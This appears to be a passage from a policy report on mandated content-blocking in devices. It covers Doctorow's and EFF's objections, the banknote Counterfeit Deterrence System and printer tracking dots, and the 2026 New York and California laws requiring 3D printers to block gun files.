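Doctorow thinks secrecy follows from the same need for control. People delete software that works against them if they can find it, so the manufacturer has to hide it and give some distant party more authority over the machine than the owner has. Attackers can exploit the same concealment. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that secretly installed copy-prevention software. It hid some files from the computer's owner, and virus writers soon hid their own programs in the same way. Doctorow expects similar problems with 3D printers designed to block the printing of guns. Criminals would get around the block, and everyone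 else would own a printer that an attacker could disable or use to put hidden flaws into printed parts.

Governments finally pass laws against tampering that restrict information about how to do it, because a lock is not much use if anyone can look up how to open it. Doctorow considers this the worst part, because such a law can make it a crime to warn people about weaknesses in devices they depend on. He compares lawmakers to the old lady in the nursery rhyme, who swallows a bird to catch the spider she swallowed to catch the fly.

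Each new restriction creates pressure for another, and lawmakers have partly given in to that pressure with 3D printers. EFF reported that an early version of California's 2026 bill on printed guns would have made it a misdemeanour for owners to disable the check. New York's law of the same year also restricts sharing design files for gun parts. But lawmakers in both states softened their bills after protests. New York reduced the offence of sharing files from a felony to a misdemeanour, and California removed civil enforcement and a $25,000 penalty, according to Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*.

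### How a control could spread to other content

Building a check into every device is expensive, but once devices have one and download regular updates for it, adding another forbidden item costs very little. EFF points out that none of the 3D-printer bills it examined limited those updates to firearms. It imagines Nintendo blocking a toy Pikachu, John Deere blocking a spare tractor part, and governments blocking "obscene" symbols or the whistles that communities use against the US immigration agency. The control could also spread beyond New York, because the state is one of the largest consumer markets in the country and EFF expects manufacturers to build one version of a printer and sell it everywhere.

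Doctorow adds a political reason. In 2011 he argued that the entertainment industry was only the first of many interests that would want such controls, and a fairly weak one. Others would have more influence and more serious complaints, for example about radios that new software could make interfere with air traffic control. His *Four Horsemen of the 3D Printing Apocalypse*, from the same year, discussed a Charles Stross novel in which printers check each job against a blacklist of forbidden shapes. New York and California have now legislated for something close to that. The demand for controls has spread beyond copyright, as he predicted. This is a weaker point than EFF's claim that people will turn an existing control to new content, because New York and California had to pass new laws to get their controls.

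The risk that a control will be reused against other content depends a good deal on how it recognises content. EFF accepts that the banknote block in some copiers is different from a block on gun parts, because it looks for a specific design that does not change. Gun parts are defined by what they do, so somebody has to keep adding new designs to the list of blocked items, and that person could also add a toy. A phone's nudity detector could not find political leaflets unless someone retrained or replaced it, but a company that already updates the detector remotely could do that without asking the phone's owner.

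A 2025 California law offers a recent test of the claim that controls spread, though it concerns users' ages and not forbidden content. The law requires operating systems to sort users into age brackets. Within a year, lawmakers were considering a bill to make all browsers and websites request users' ages too, according to EFF's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026). By July they had backed away from that extension, and EFF continued to oppose the original law. The case shows that a control can quickly attract proposals to widen it, and that public opposition can stop them. Opponents would find it harder to resist an addition to a list that a manufacturer keeps private. That is one reason EFF objects that the working group writing New York's standard has no duty to work in public.

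### Ineffective controls and illegitimate ones

In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote of the New York proposal, "I get the policy goals here, but the solution just won't work." He called it the same problem as DRM. This objection is about effectiveness, so it would not apply to a printer that reliably blocked guns and nothing else.

Doctorow also expects such controls to fail, but he would object to them even if they worked. He expects to need a hearing aid one day, which will be a computer inside his body, and his car is a computer he puts his body into. He doesn't want either to hide information from him or run processes he can't stop. On this view, a control that worked perfectly would be worse than one that people could get around, because nobody could escape it if a bad government took it over.

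Many of EFF's objections are about practical drawbacks. Owners would depend on one company's software and supplies, small manufacturers would struggle to pay for the check, and the check would block some film props and toys. Drawbacks like these can outweigh a control's benefits even if it works. People who share Doctorow's principle could still object if the drawbacks turned out to be small, but people who object only because of the drawbacks should then change their minds.

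The claim that controls fail is in tension with the claim that they are dangerous. In *Four Horsemen* Doctorow wrote that an owner with enough knowledge, or just access to the internet, can "trivially" unlock a device. If everyone did that, a blacklist in a printer would be little threat to anyone's freedom. If most people keep whatever the manufacturer installs, the threat is real, but the control will also stop some people from misusing the machine. Both claims can be true only if honest users mostly put up with the control while wrongdoers mostly get around it. Doctorow says this happened with early copy protection on software, which annoyed paying customers and did not affect pirates. It could well happen with people who print guns, but it seems less likely with fake nudes, since undressing apps require no skill.

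In *Dead canary in the coalmine*, Doctorow calls the general-purpose nature of computers "an iron law of nature". He is right that a computer can run any program, so an owner who has full control of one can always run software without the check. But the theory of computing can't predict how many owners will bother, because that depends on how people behave.

Doctorow's principle is also unclear about whose wishes a machine should follow. One of his examples is the Lower Merion School District near Philadelphia, which gave students laptops with hidden surveillance software and photographed them thousands of times, sometimes undressed and in their homes. The district had issued the laptops, so a rule that computers must obey their owners might have protected the district. The students needed a right, as users, to know what the machine was doing and to stop it. But if users have that right,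 parents and employers may lose some control over the devices they provide. Doctorow himself demands that people be able to examine and end the processes on their devices. A nudity warning that the phone's user can see and switch off would meet that demand.

### Narrow limits and imperfect controls

Supporters of device controls can reply that narrow limits already exist and have not ruined the machines that have them. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, proposed that slicers imitate the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which prevents people from opening, editing or printing pictures of banknotes in programs such as Photoshop. Photoshop is still a very capable program, which is good evidence that a product can carry a narrow limit. But the example does not address Doctorow's worry about locked machines, because the check applies only within Photoshop. The computer's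 owner can install another image editor, and Adobe does not need to control the rest of the machine.

The comparison with banknotes is also weaker for 3D printers. Weinberg (2026), who writes about the law of 3D printing, notes that people can build these printers from open-source parts in dozens of ways, and that most run open-source software. He concludes that no law can ensure that a check installed in one stays there. He places ordinary paper printers at the opposite extreme.

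A stronger reply is that a control can reduce harm without stopping everyone. Gun-safety advocates told Fortune (2026) that 3D printers give people who cannot legally buy guns, such as children and convicted felons, a new way to get them. Even an imperfect block might turn some of them away. *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), a statement by the gun-control group Everytown, lists recent police finds in California, including 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom. These cases show that people print guns, but not how many would have given up if the printer had blocked the job. Someone who has made that many guns is probably persistent enough to look for a way around the block. EFF argues that skilled users need to find a workaround only once, because anyone able to print a gun today could then copy it. That is plausible for people who are already looking for gun designs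 online, but less so for someone acting on impulse.

Supporters who rely on this reply have to accept the modest goal of deterring careless and impatient people. A visible check that a determined owner can remove might achieve much of that goal, with less need for secrecy or criminal penalties than a stricter system would have. But Everytown has also asked lawmakers to make it "impossible" to print a gun on a 3D printer. If lawmakers adopt that goal, any owner who keeps control of a printer is an obstacle to it, and they have a reason to take each of the steps Doctorow fears.

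California moved partway towards the modest goal. Its bill originally required a check that could stop "a technically skilled user". By June 2026 the check only had to "substantially reduce the likelihood of foreseeable circumvention attempts". The change is better read as replacing an impossible standard with one that a manufacturer might meet, although EFF took it as a sign that lawmakers no longer expected the control to work. Owners still had little choice, because the June version allowed open-source software only if it included a compliant check.

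### What evidence can decide

Nobody can yet say whether blocking reduces the number of printed guns. Morales (2026) reported in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that California's law exempts existing machines and depends on an industry standard that nobody has written. In New York, the working group still had to decide what the law would require. Once printers with the check are on sale, police could record the make and age of each printer they seize along with printed guns. If nearly all the guns came from older or home-built machines, researchers would still have to find out whether the block had deterred anyone or had only moved gun makers to other printers.

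Security researchers could test Doctorow's warning about hidden weaknesses by examining the blocking software, but only if the law allowed it. A broad ban on tampering would suppress evidence of the harm it causes. Researchers could also test the claim that controls spread by following many mandated controls for ten years and counting how many came to cover things the original law did not mention. Doctorow and EFF argue from examples and predictions, which show that controls can spread but not how often they do.

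Legislators could not learn from such a study how much an owner's control over a machine is worth when the restriction works and causes no other harm. People who share Doctorow's principle will still disagree about how far to take it. For example, many who would refuse to wear a hearing aid that someone else controls have never minded a photocopier that won't copy banknotes.

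## Can a device recognise forbidden content? The evidence from banknotes

By the early 1990s, colour photocopiers were so good that someone with no training in engraving or printing could make notes that might fool a busy shopkeeper. This worried central banks. Those of the Group of Ten (G10) set up a study group on copiers and scanners, according to Mitchell's article *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended* in the trade newsletter Currency News. The system that eventually resulted checks all pictures, AI-made or not, and provides unusually good evidence on whether an ordinary office machine can recognise forbidden content.

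### From copiers to home computers

In the *Report on the legal protection of banknotes* (1999), experts at the European Central Bank (ECB) concluded that even extremely rapid progress in making secure notes would probably not match the threat from reproduction equipment, and they wanted the equipment itself to block the copying of banknotes. This was fairly easy to arrange for copiers because Japanese companies made virtually all the advanced colour machines and a single trade association represented them. The central banks could reach most of the market by talking to that association, and the ECB judged that voluntary agreements had worked for high-quality copiers.

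Home computers were harder to cover because a counterfeiter could use a scanner from one company, an image editor from another and a printer from a third. In May 2000 the G10 governors authorised a group of central banks to develop a system against counterfeiting with personal computers, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000). The group was already asking manufacturers and software developers for help.

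The result was the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), which the central banks made public in March 2004 through BIS's *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). By then the group behind it was called the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG). It had 27 member banks in 2005 and now lists 36 central banks and note-printing authorities.

No G10 rule required companies to join. The central banks offered the code free of charge, kept participants' names confidential and promised that customers would notice no loss of performance. Their draft answers for the press, *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, later became public through EFF. The draft is dated 2008 but refers to the end of 2003 as a future date, so most of it is probably older. According to the draft, every major inkjet printer maker in the world was taking part, millions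 of protected devices were already in use, and the central banks expected tens of millions by the end of 2003.

The draft describes a feature that "raises the cost, time, and visibility" of making a banknote with a computer, and calls it one of several layers of security. Because the central banks did not expect to stop every counterfeiter, they could start with new products and leave old ones alone.

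### What the machine looks for

Central banks print at least two kinds of machine-readable mark on their notes. Both are known mainly because outsiders found them.

One pattern that copiers recognise is a group of five small rings, always in the same arrangement, which designers repeat across a banknote and often work into the decoration. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, described it in 2002 after experimenting with a colour copier that refused to copy banknotes. He named it the EURion constellation because he found it on euro notes and it reminded him of the stars in Orion. A copier can look for five rings at fixed relative distances without identifying anything else on the note, so one pattern can protect many currencies. On the US 20-dollar note of 2003, the zeros of small yellow 20s on the back form the rings. The central banks' draft includes a question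 about whether those yellow numbers are a security feature, with the answer that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury do not comment on confidential features.

The second mark is a digital watermark from the American company Digimarc, which Mitchell describes as central to the CDS. Designers embed it in the note's artwork. In 2004 Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, examined image-editing software and found that its banknote detector did not depend on the rings. The copier and software checks are therefore separate, although people often confuse them.

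The details of the banknote watermark are secret, but the general principle of such watermarks is well known. The designer slightly lightens or darkens many places in an image, in a pattern that only the detector's makers know. The detector checks the same places in a new image, adding differences in the expected direction and subtracting those in the opposite direction. These differences accumulate if the image is marked and mostly cancel out if it isn't.

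A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the designer alters *n* places, each by an amount *a*, and the ordinary variation of the picture at each place has a standard deviation of *s*. The mark adds *na* to the total, while the random variation has a standard deviation of only *s*√*n*, so the mark stands out by *a*√*n*/*s* standard deviations. With 10,000 places and changes a tenth as large as the ordinary variation, that comes to ten standard deviations. A detector with its threshold at five would mistake an unmarked picture for a marked one about once in 3.5 million tries, and would miss a marked one equally rarely. Real pictures don't fit this calculation exactly, because neighbouring places resemble each other and a scanned note may be crooked, creased or dirty. But a banknote designer can still choose a mark that ordinary pictures almost never contain by chance,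 whereas someone building a nudity classifier cannot choose what distinguishes nude pictures from pictures of statues and swimmers.

Companies that adopted the CDS received the detector as sealed code. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, and Jasc, which made the rival program Paint Shop Pro, reportedly never learned how it worked. They could pass it an image and act on the result. Secrecy makes it harder for counterfeiters to study the mark, but it also means that a software company can't check what else the code might recognise and has to trust the central banks. CBCDG says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the system does not track anyone's use of a computer and that independent testers have confirmed that it does not affect privacy. Such a test can establish what a particular version does, but users still have to trust whoever supplies the next one.

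### A banknote is not always a counterfeit

The detector can recognise a picture of a banknote but not counterfeiting, which depends on what somebody means to do with the picture. Advertisers, newspapers and teachers have ordinary reasons to reproduce money, and in 1999 the ECB found that every EU member state except Italy already allowed some reproductions. The conditions varied by country and concerned the copy's size, material and colours, whether it was printed on one side or both, and sometimes its purpose. A scanner can't detect most of these things, because the user has not printed anything yet.

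Banknote detection has the same problem of missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor described for phishing emails. The central banks responded by blocking lawful and unlawful copying alike and giving lawful users another source of images. Where the technology restricts copying, the country's central bank supplies approved images of its notes, under an arrangement CBCDG announced in 2004. A blocked user sees a message and a link to a website with the rules. This works because few people need a picture of a banknote, those who do can usually wait, and one institution has the authority to approve a picture for everyone.

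Even so, users objected when they found the check. Photoshop CS shipped with the CDS in October 2003, and the press reported on it the following January, two months before the official announcement. Adobe's spokesman confirmed the code to Route Fifty (*Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*) and said that other image programs and many digital colour copiers already had it. The central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise it, but Adobe now promised to explain the feature on its website.

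Some artists and graphic designers complained that the check would interfere with lawful work using pictures of money. The best-known complaints concerned real banknotes in legitimate projects rather than other images mistaken for banknotes, as one would expect from a detector that recognises banknotes well but has no information about the user's purpose. Journalists soon reported that people could circumvent the check.

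The secrecy justified users' suspicion more than the blocking did. People had paid for a professional tool and learned from the press that it contained a restriction designed by someone else. The central banks had a reason to keep the recognition method confidential, but much less reason to hide the check's existence, since a counterfeiter would discover it at the first attempt. A warning would have been useful to honest designers before they bought the program.

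### Why the law did not require it

Singapore banned imports of photocopiers without anti-counterfeiting devices from May 1997. In July 1998 the ECB recommended an EU law and an international convention to make such devices compulsory in colour copiers and other equipment able to reproduce graphics. No EU country required them at the time, although Finland's central bank had made its own agreements since the 1970s.

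The ECB's 1999 report warned that the law it proposed would be technically difficult to write and might soon be out of date. It would also be hard to enforce and easy for counterfeiters to overcome. The experts thought it might serve more as a statement of determination than as an effective tool. They still supported it as a supplement to the voluntary agreements, partly because separate national rules could disrupt trade within the EU.

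Once the CDS existed, the ECB tried again. *Euro banknotes* (2004), an article in its monthly bulletin, reported a public consultation on EU legislation that would require manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software to include the system. Earlier that year, Schmid had asked in a written question in the European Parliament, *Veiligheidsnormen voor beeldbewerking bij scans van bankbiljetten* (2004), whether the European Commission intended to make the CDS a compulsory standard.

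The EU did not adopt such a law, and the reason is unclear. One plausible explanation is the ECB's own doubts from 1999. Another is that the voluntary system already covered the largest manufacturers, so a law would mostly have affected the rest. These included developers of open-source image editors, which cannot easily contain a secret component because users can read and change all of the code. A strict mandate would have been hardest on the developers least able to comply, and would have added little protection in the printers and programs most people used.

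Companies had good reasons to volunteer. The system cost them little and annoyed few customers, they earned little from people who wanted to copy money, and no manufacturer wanted its printer to become known as the one counterfeiters preferred. The voluntary system reached many devices partly because central banks made a narrow request. These conditions matter when legislators cite banknotes as a model.

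### What happened to counterfeiting

Counterfeits are now rare among euro banknotes, but the statistics do not show how much the CDS contributed. The table combines figures from the ECB's *Annual Report 2005* (2006), the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) and Agence Europe's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes detected remains very low*. The rates for 2004 and 2005 and the numbers of genuine notes for the other years were calculated from the published figures, so they are approximate.

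| Year | Counterfeits withdrawn | Genuine notes in circulation | Counterfeits per million genuine notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 594,000 | 9.7 billion | 61 |
| 2005 | 582,000 | 10.4 billion | 56 |
| 2023 | 467,000 | 29 billion | 16 |
| 2025 | 444,000 | 32 billion | 14 |

The counterfeiting rate fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2025. Most of the fall came from growth in the number of genuine notes, which roughly tripled, while the number of counterfeits fell by about a quarter. But people do not spend all those genuine notes. In 2004 the ECB attributed the rapid growth in circulation mainly to hoarding and to the euro's growing role abroad. A hoarded note lowers the counterfeiting rate without making counterfeiting any harder. The number of counterfeits is therefore the better measure here, though it includes only detected ones.

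The euro figures also lack a proper baseline, because euro notes entered circulation in January 2002, when manufacturers were already starting to install the CDS. The number of counterfeits rose strongly from zero in the first two years and then levelled off. Banks and police withdrew nearly 312,000 in the second half of 2003 and 307,223 in the first half of 2004, according to the ECB's *Biannual information on the counterfeiting of the euro* (2004). Counterfeits did not drop suddenly when the central banks announced the CDS, but there was little reason to expect this, since manufacturers were adding it gradually and old scanners and printers still worked.

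American evidence from the same period looks worse for the system. Robert Schafrik, who chaired a committee on counterfeiting for the US National Academies, said in *What's in Your Wallet*, a report in the trade magazine Photonics, that more than half of counterfeiters used digital tools by 2007, up from fewer than 1% less than ten years earlier. The committee's report, the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), identified the most significant threat as casual counterfeiters with little or no traditional skill, the people whom a check in a home printer should discourage.

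Schafrik's percentages show that digital counterfeiting grew despite the CDS, but not that the CDS had no effect. Scanners and printers became cheaper and much better during those years, so digital counterfeiting might have grown even faster without the check. The percentages also describe counterfeiters rather than the value of their notes, and a hundred amateurs with inkjet printers may do less damage than one professional with a printing press.

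Several other things changed at the same time. From 2013 the ECB introduced a second series of notes with new security features. Police forces shared information through Europol, and from 2005 the ECB required banks to check notes for authenticity before giving them out again. The National Academies describe deterrence as a chain of such measures, from the design of the note to the removal of fakes from circulation, and point out that the effect of each measure depends on the type of counterfeiter. A block in Photoshop, for example, will not stop a state that runs a secret press.

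Comparing currencies would not solve the problem either. The ECB warned in 2004 that such comparisons are misleading, because no other currency circulates in the same way or has the same set of denominations as the euro. Under its privacy promise, the CDS does not track its users, so it gives researchers no count of how many attempts it stopped or how many people then gave up.

The counterfeits themselves would be better evidence. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) breaks down US counterfeits from fiscal year 2005 by production technology and type of counterfeiter. One year's figures can't show a trend, but central banks could publish such a breakdown every year, along with the share of scanners and printers that contain the system. If counterfeiters increasingly favoured equipment without it, that would be fairly good evidence that the system was hindering them. It would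 still not show how many people had stopped counterfeiting altogether.

The central banks evidently think the system is worth keeping, since they renewed Digimarc's contract, which now runs until the end of 2029. But the renewal is weak evidence of a large effect, because the system costs little compared with the damage from losing public confidence in cash.

### Printers that keep a record

As another measure against counterfeiting, many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every colour page, including pages that have nothing to do with money. The dots do not stop anyone from printing, and they are so small and pale that readers rarely notice them. In 2004 Peter Crean, a researcher at Xerox, told PC World that the company had developed the technique about twenty years earlier to ease fears that its colour machines would be used for counterfeiting.

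EFF published a decoding of one version of the yellow-dot code in 2005. Its researchers collected test pages that volunteers had printed on many machines. Under blue light and magnification, the yellow dots appear dark and can be mapped. The researchers compared pages printed at different times on the same printer, and pages from different printers. Dots that changed with the time of printing had to encode the date or time, and those that stayed the same on one printer but differed on another could identify the printer.

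In Xerox's DocuColor series, the pattern was a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, repeated over the whole page. One row and one column were used to detect reading errors. Each of the other 14 columns had seven positions that could hold a dot or be left blank, so it could represent any number from 0 to 127. Together, these columns recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing, to the minute. Other manufacturers used different patterns. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018), by Timo Richter and colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden, reported that nearly all modern colour laser printers add tracking dots, and decoded another pattern.

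The dots encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing, but not the owner's name. To find the owner, an investigator needs sales records, a warranty registration or the printer itself. For an office printer, that may take one telephone call, and the time of printing can narrow the search to one employee.

A tracking system of this kind marks every document instead of trying to recognise counterfeits, so it has no false positives in the usual sense. But it harms everyone who has a lawful reason to print anonymously, such as a person distributing leaflets against a government or an employee reporting misconduct. Many of them do not know that the dots exist. In 2008 Franco Frattini, then the EU's justice commissioner, told the European Parliament that printing information that could identify individuals might violate their rights to privacy and data protection.

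The record can easily serve another purpose, as the case of Reality Winner shows. In 2017 Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked a classified report to the news site The Intercept, which published a scan of it. Outsiders soon found yellow dots in the scan and read the date, the time and the printer's serial number from them. It is doubtful that the dots helped to catch her, since the FBI's affidavit described other evidence, including logs of who had printed the report. But a measure that manufacturers introduced against counterfeiters had recorded the origin of a leaked document without any change to the printer.

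This supports part of EFF's worry about controls spreading to new purposes. The CDS supports it less, because after more than twenty years there is no public sign that central banks have used it to block anything except banknotes. The CDS detects only marks on banknotes, while a record of who printed a page is useful to anyone who wants to trace it.

### Who puts the mark there

Central banks can make banknotes easy for devices to recognise because they issue the notes themselves. They can put a mark on every new genuine note and test it before a new design enters circulation. They also know exactly what each note looks like, and the number of designs is small.

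The mark on a banknote can also work against counterfeiters who don't want to cooperate. Their copies have to resemble the original closely enough to pass, and a faithful copy tends to reproduce the mark. Leaving it out takes extra effort and may make the copy worse.

AI output differs from banknotes on almost every point. It carries a mark only if the generator or its host adds one, and a fake nude is just as convincing without a watermark. An AI watermark normally shows where a picture came from, not whether it is forbidden. A printer that refused every marked picture would reject birthday cards along with abusive images, and would still print abusive images that had no mark.

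The person shown in a fake nude is the nearest equivalent to the central bank, because she benefits if devices recognise the picture. But she did not design the picture, and she can't put a mark on her face that every camera will record and every generator will preserve. A central bank can protect a note before anyone tries to copy it, whereas she can submit a fingerprint of an abusive image only after she has found it.

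AI may also challenge the banknote system itself. In its *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025) on an EU programme against counterfeiting, the ECB welcomed attention to the threats from artificial intelligence and described the CDS as a response to digital imaging tools. A model that draws a banknote from scratch instead of copying one might not reproduce the marks designed for machines to detect. There is no public information on how existing detectors respond to such pictures. The central banks are well placed to find out, since they already run a centre that tests new reproduction equipment.

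The banknote system therefore shows that a device can recognise forbidden content in a favourable case, where a single issuer wants its product to be recognised and any good copy must imitate that product. Gun parts have no such issuer, and a person who designs one for home printing has good reason to leave out any mark that would make a printer refuse it.

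## When the forbidden object resembles ordinary ones: gun parts and 3D printers

In 2026 New York and California each passed a law that aims to make 3D printers refuse to print guns. Both laws cover every design file, regardless of who or what made it. They are the closest current test of a mandatory check inside an output device, because manufacturers adopted the banknote check voluntarily. The banknote check also looks for marks, whereas a 3D printer would have to recognize a gun part by its shape alone. Legislators were unsure that this was possible, so each state made its ban on printers without blocking technology depend on whether blocking proves feasible.

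### New York's law

New York's law is part of the state budget, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) sets out the technical rules. A printer must not start any job until a detection program has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Even a spoon needs this clearance, whereas a photocopier copies anything it does not recognise as money. If the program runs on a remote server and the connection fails, the printer must not start any new job until the connection is restored.

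The forbidden parts include unfinished frames and receivers (the body of a gun, which holds its other parts together), any "major component" of a firearm, and devices that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The law's definition of a 3D printer covers machines that cut an object out of solid material from a design file, as well as those that build one up in layers, so the rule extends to computer-controlled milling machines in ordinary workshops.

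The hardest question is what standards detection programs should meet, and legislators left it to a working group. Two state agencies and the State University of New York have 90 days from the law's effective date to convene the group, with experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence, digital security, gun regulation and product safety. The group then has a year to recommend minimum standards for the programs and for protecting them against circumvention. The state has nine months to turn the recommendations into rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) gave the effective date as mid-June 2026. If every step takes all the time allowed, the ban will start around June 2029.

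The group can also halt the process by deciding that blocking is not technologically feasible. The state then does not have to issue any rules until the group changes its mind, and the ban does not start without them. The law does not say how accurate a detector must be for blocking to count as feasible, so a group willing to accept many false positives could approve software that a stricter group would reject.

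The law also allows the state to build a library of gun design files, including scans of guns that police have seized. The library could give printer manufacturers, software companies and researchers the files they need to develop detectors. But it would also be a well-organised set of working gun designs, so the law requires safeguards and forbids users to pass the files on. The library can contain only designs that somebody has already found, so matching files against it has the usual weakness of missing new ones.

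The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans anyone from selling or delivering a printer without the check, with no exception for second-hand machines. The attorney general can ask a court to stop such sales, and people harmed by a violation can sue. Members of the gun industry also face a penalty of $5,000 for each unlawful product. The ban exempts only buyers who have both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence and who get written permission before each purchase, so schools and hospitals cannot buy an unrestricted printer.

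### California's AB 2047

California reached a more cautious result after seven months of amendments. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2047, sponsored by the gun-control group Everytown, on 17 February 2026. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) collects the official summaries of each version. In the first version, the state's Department of Justice would have tested and certified detection programs. By May, legislators had replaced certification with attestations by manufacturers that their printers complied.

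The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) describes the version of 15 June, which was the most detailed. The department had to publish performance standards by 1 September 2028, manufacturers had to submit their attestations by 1 March 2029, and the sales ban would begin on 1 December 2029. The standards had to set acceptable rates for false positives and for false negatives, which are gun files that the check lets through, but could not require a false-negative rate of zero. Detectors also had to recognise gun files commonly shared on internet forums, including modified versions, and receive regular updates.

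Manufacturers could put the check in the printer's firmware, the built-in software that runs the machine, or in the slicer, the program that turns a design into a list of movements for the printer. A detector in the firmware would have to work out the object's shape from those movements, but owners could keep preparing their files with any program. Detection would be easier in the slicer, which has the complete shape, but the printer would then have to refuse instructions from every other slicer. The bill also allowed other designs that would work with open-source software, as long as they resisted circumvention at least as well as these two.

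The June version still made it a misdemeanour to disable the check in order to make guns, or to sell modified printers to help others make them.

GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September. The law contains no error-rate requirements and does not specify where the check should run. From July 2027, the Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM International, a private organisation that writes industrial standards, has published a standard for blocking guns on 3D printers that demonstrates blocking is technologically feasible. Once it has, the department has up to 24 months to publish its own requirements, and the sales ban begins a year later.

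| Version of AB 2047 | Who sets the standard | Start of the sales ban | Crime of circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2026 | Department of Justice, which also certifies detectors | 1 March 2029 | Yes |
| 15 June 2026 | Department of Justice | 1 December 2029 | Yes |
| 2 July 2026 | Department of Justice | 1 December 2029 | No |
| Enacted, 26 September 2026 | ASTM first, then the Department of Justice | One year after the department publishes its requirements | No |

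If ASTM has published no standard by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to look for one or act on one published later, though the law does not expressly forbid it to do so. If ASTM published a suitable standard just before that date and the department took all the time allowed, the ban would start in mid-2032.

New York's ban goes ahead unless experts find blocking infeasible, while California's starts only if a standard shows that blocking is feasible. If the evidence stays unclear, New York could have a ban and California none. The two processes may influence each other, because California's department can borrow from another state's standards when it writes its own. But California's process can't start without a standard from ASTM, even if New York already has one.

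### Why California changed its mind

The Assembly passed the bill by 58 votes to 19 in May and approved the final version by 60 to 18 in August. Legislators evidently still wanted to stop people from printing guns but had become less willing to promise that the technology would be ready by a particular date.

In *AB 2047* (2026), an analysis dated 30 June, staff of the California Senate Committee on Public Safety could not identify any existing performance standards for gun-file detectors. They were unsure whether the Department of Justice had the technical capacity to write its own standards or evaluate someone else's. They also had information that ASTM would not publish its standard until a few months before the department's September 2028 deadline, and they suggested giving the department more time.

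In the same analysis, the staff asked what it meant to "circumvent" the check, and whether any modification of a printer would count. They thought hobbyists were unlikely to face prosecution, because the crime required an intent to make guns. Even so, the official summary of the next version, from 2 July, no longer mentions the crime.

Opposition was also broadening. The Judiciary Committee's list of opponents, from 23 June, was mostly gun-rights groups and manufacturing companies. A week later, the Public Safety Committee's list also included the American Civil Liberties Union's California branch, the Free Software Foundation, the repair company iFixit and several community workshops. The civil-liberties groups' objections differed from those of the gun-rights campaigners.

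The condition about ASTM appeared in August. Fabbaloo, a trade publication about 3D printing, reported that the last Senate committee had approved the bill "with amendments" without presenting them at its meeting. Its writer Kerry Stevenson speculated that legislators knew the check could not work but did not want to vote against a gun-safety bill, so they passed the decision to an outside body that could take the blame. That may be true of some of them, but the staff's concerns are enough to explain most of the change. The department had no standard to use and might not be able to write one, so the legislature made the law wait for ASTM, which might be able to.

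Whether the condition will ever be met is disputed. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) argues that reliable detection is impossible, predicts that ASTM will therefore never issue a standard, and considers the law "effectively neutered". But information given to the committee staff suggests that ASTM was already planning to publish one in 2028. A standard could explain how to test a detector without showing that any detector passes. The department would then have to decide whether such a standard demonstrates feasibility.

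### Can software recognise a gun part?

Matching files exactly against a library of known guns fails if somebody changes the file, so supporters of the laws rely on a looser comparison. *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026) describes a program that would analyse an object's shape, dimensions and other structural features, and reject any design that closely resembled a part in the library. Solomon Diamond, who teaches engineering at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies trees from photographs.

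Everytown told the Judiciary Committee that this technology already exists, and Moms Demand Action's *California Assembly Passes Landmark Bill* (2026) makes the same claim. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops geometric search, told Lieb that the technology was mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". Geometric search may well be mature for finding similar parts in an engineering firm's catalogue, where an engineer reviews the results and a wrong one wastes a few seconds. A printer would have to accept or refuse jobs without human review, and some users would try to get forbidden parts past it.

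The public debate includes almost no measurements of how accurately detectors distinguish gun files from ordinary ones. Neither Senate committee's analysis cites a published test that ran a detector on both kinds of file and reported how often it was wrong. Chultarsky's statement gave no error rates either. Companies or universities may have run such tests, but legislators had no results from them when they voted.

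A useful test would need known gun files, versions that skilled people had altered to evade the detector, and a large sample of ordinary designs, including many pipes, brackets and tools. A good score on the known files would show only that list matching works. The altered files would test how well the detector resists evasion, and the ordinary designs would measure its false positive rate. Because nearly all print jobs are lawful, even a low false positive rate could block more harmless objects than guns. California now exempts people who distribute gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology from its civil liability for sharing them, which removes one obstacle to testing.

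Critics cite several objects that could confuse a detector. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that some harmless pipes might look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a part that converts a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Mir expects more such mistakes as the detector becomes more aggressive. Stevenson says a hand drill looks somewhat like a gun, and that designers could make their guns look like drills if the software let drills through.

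A better detector might avoid some of these mistakes. A wall hanger and a conversion part can look alike but differ in small details that the mechanism needs, and the detector could learn to check those details. But it could not distinguish a gun barrel from a tube with the same dimensions, because the difference lies in what the owner plans to do with it. Fabbaloo makes a similar point about replicas. This is again a problem of missing context, which more computing power will not solve.

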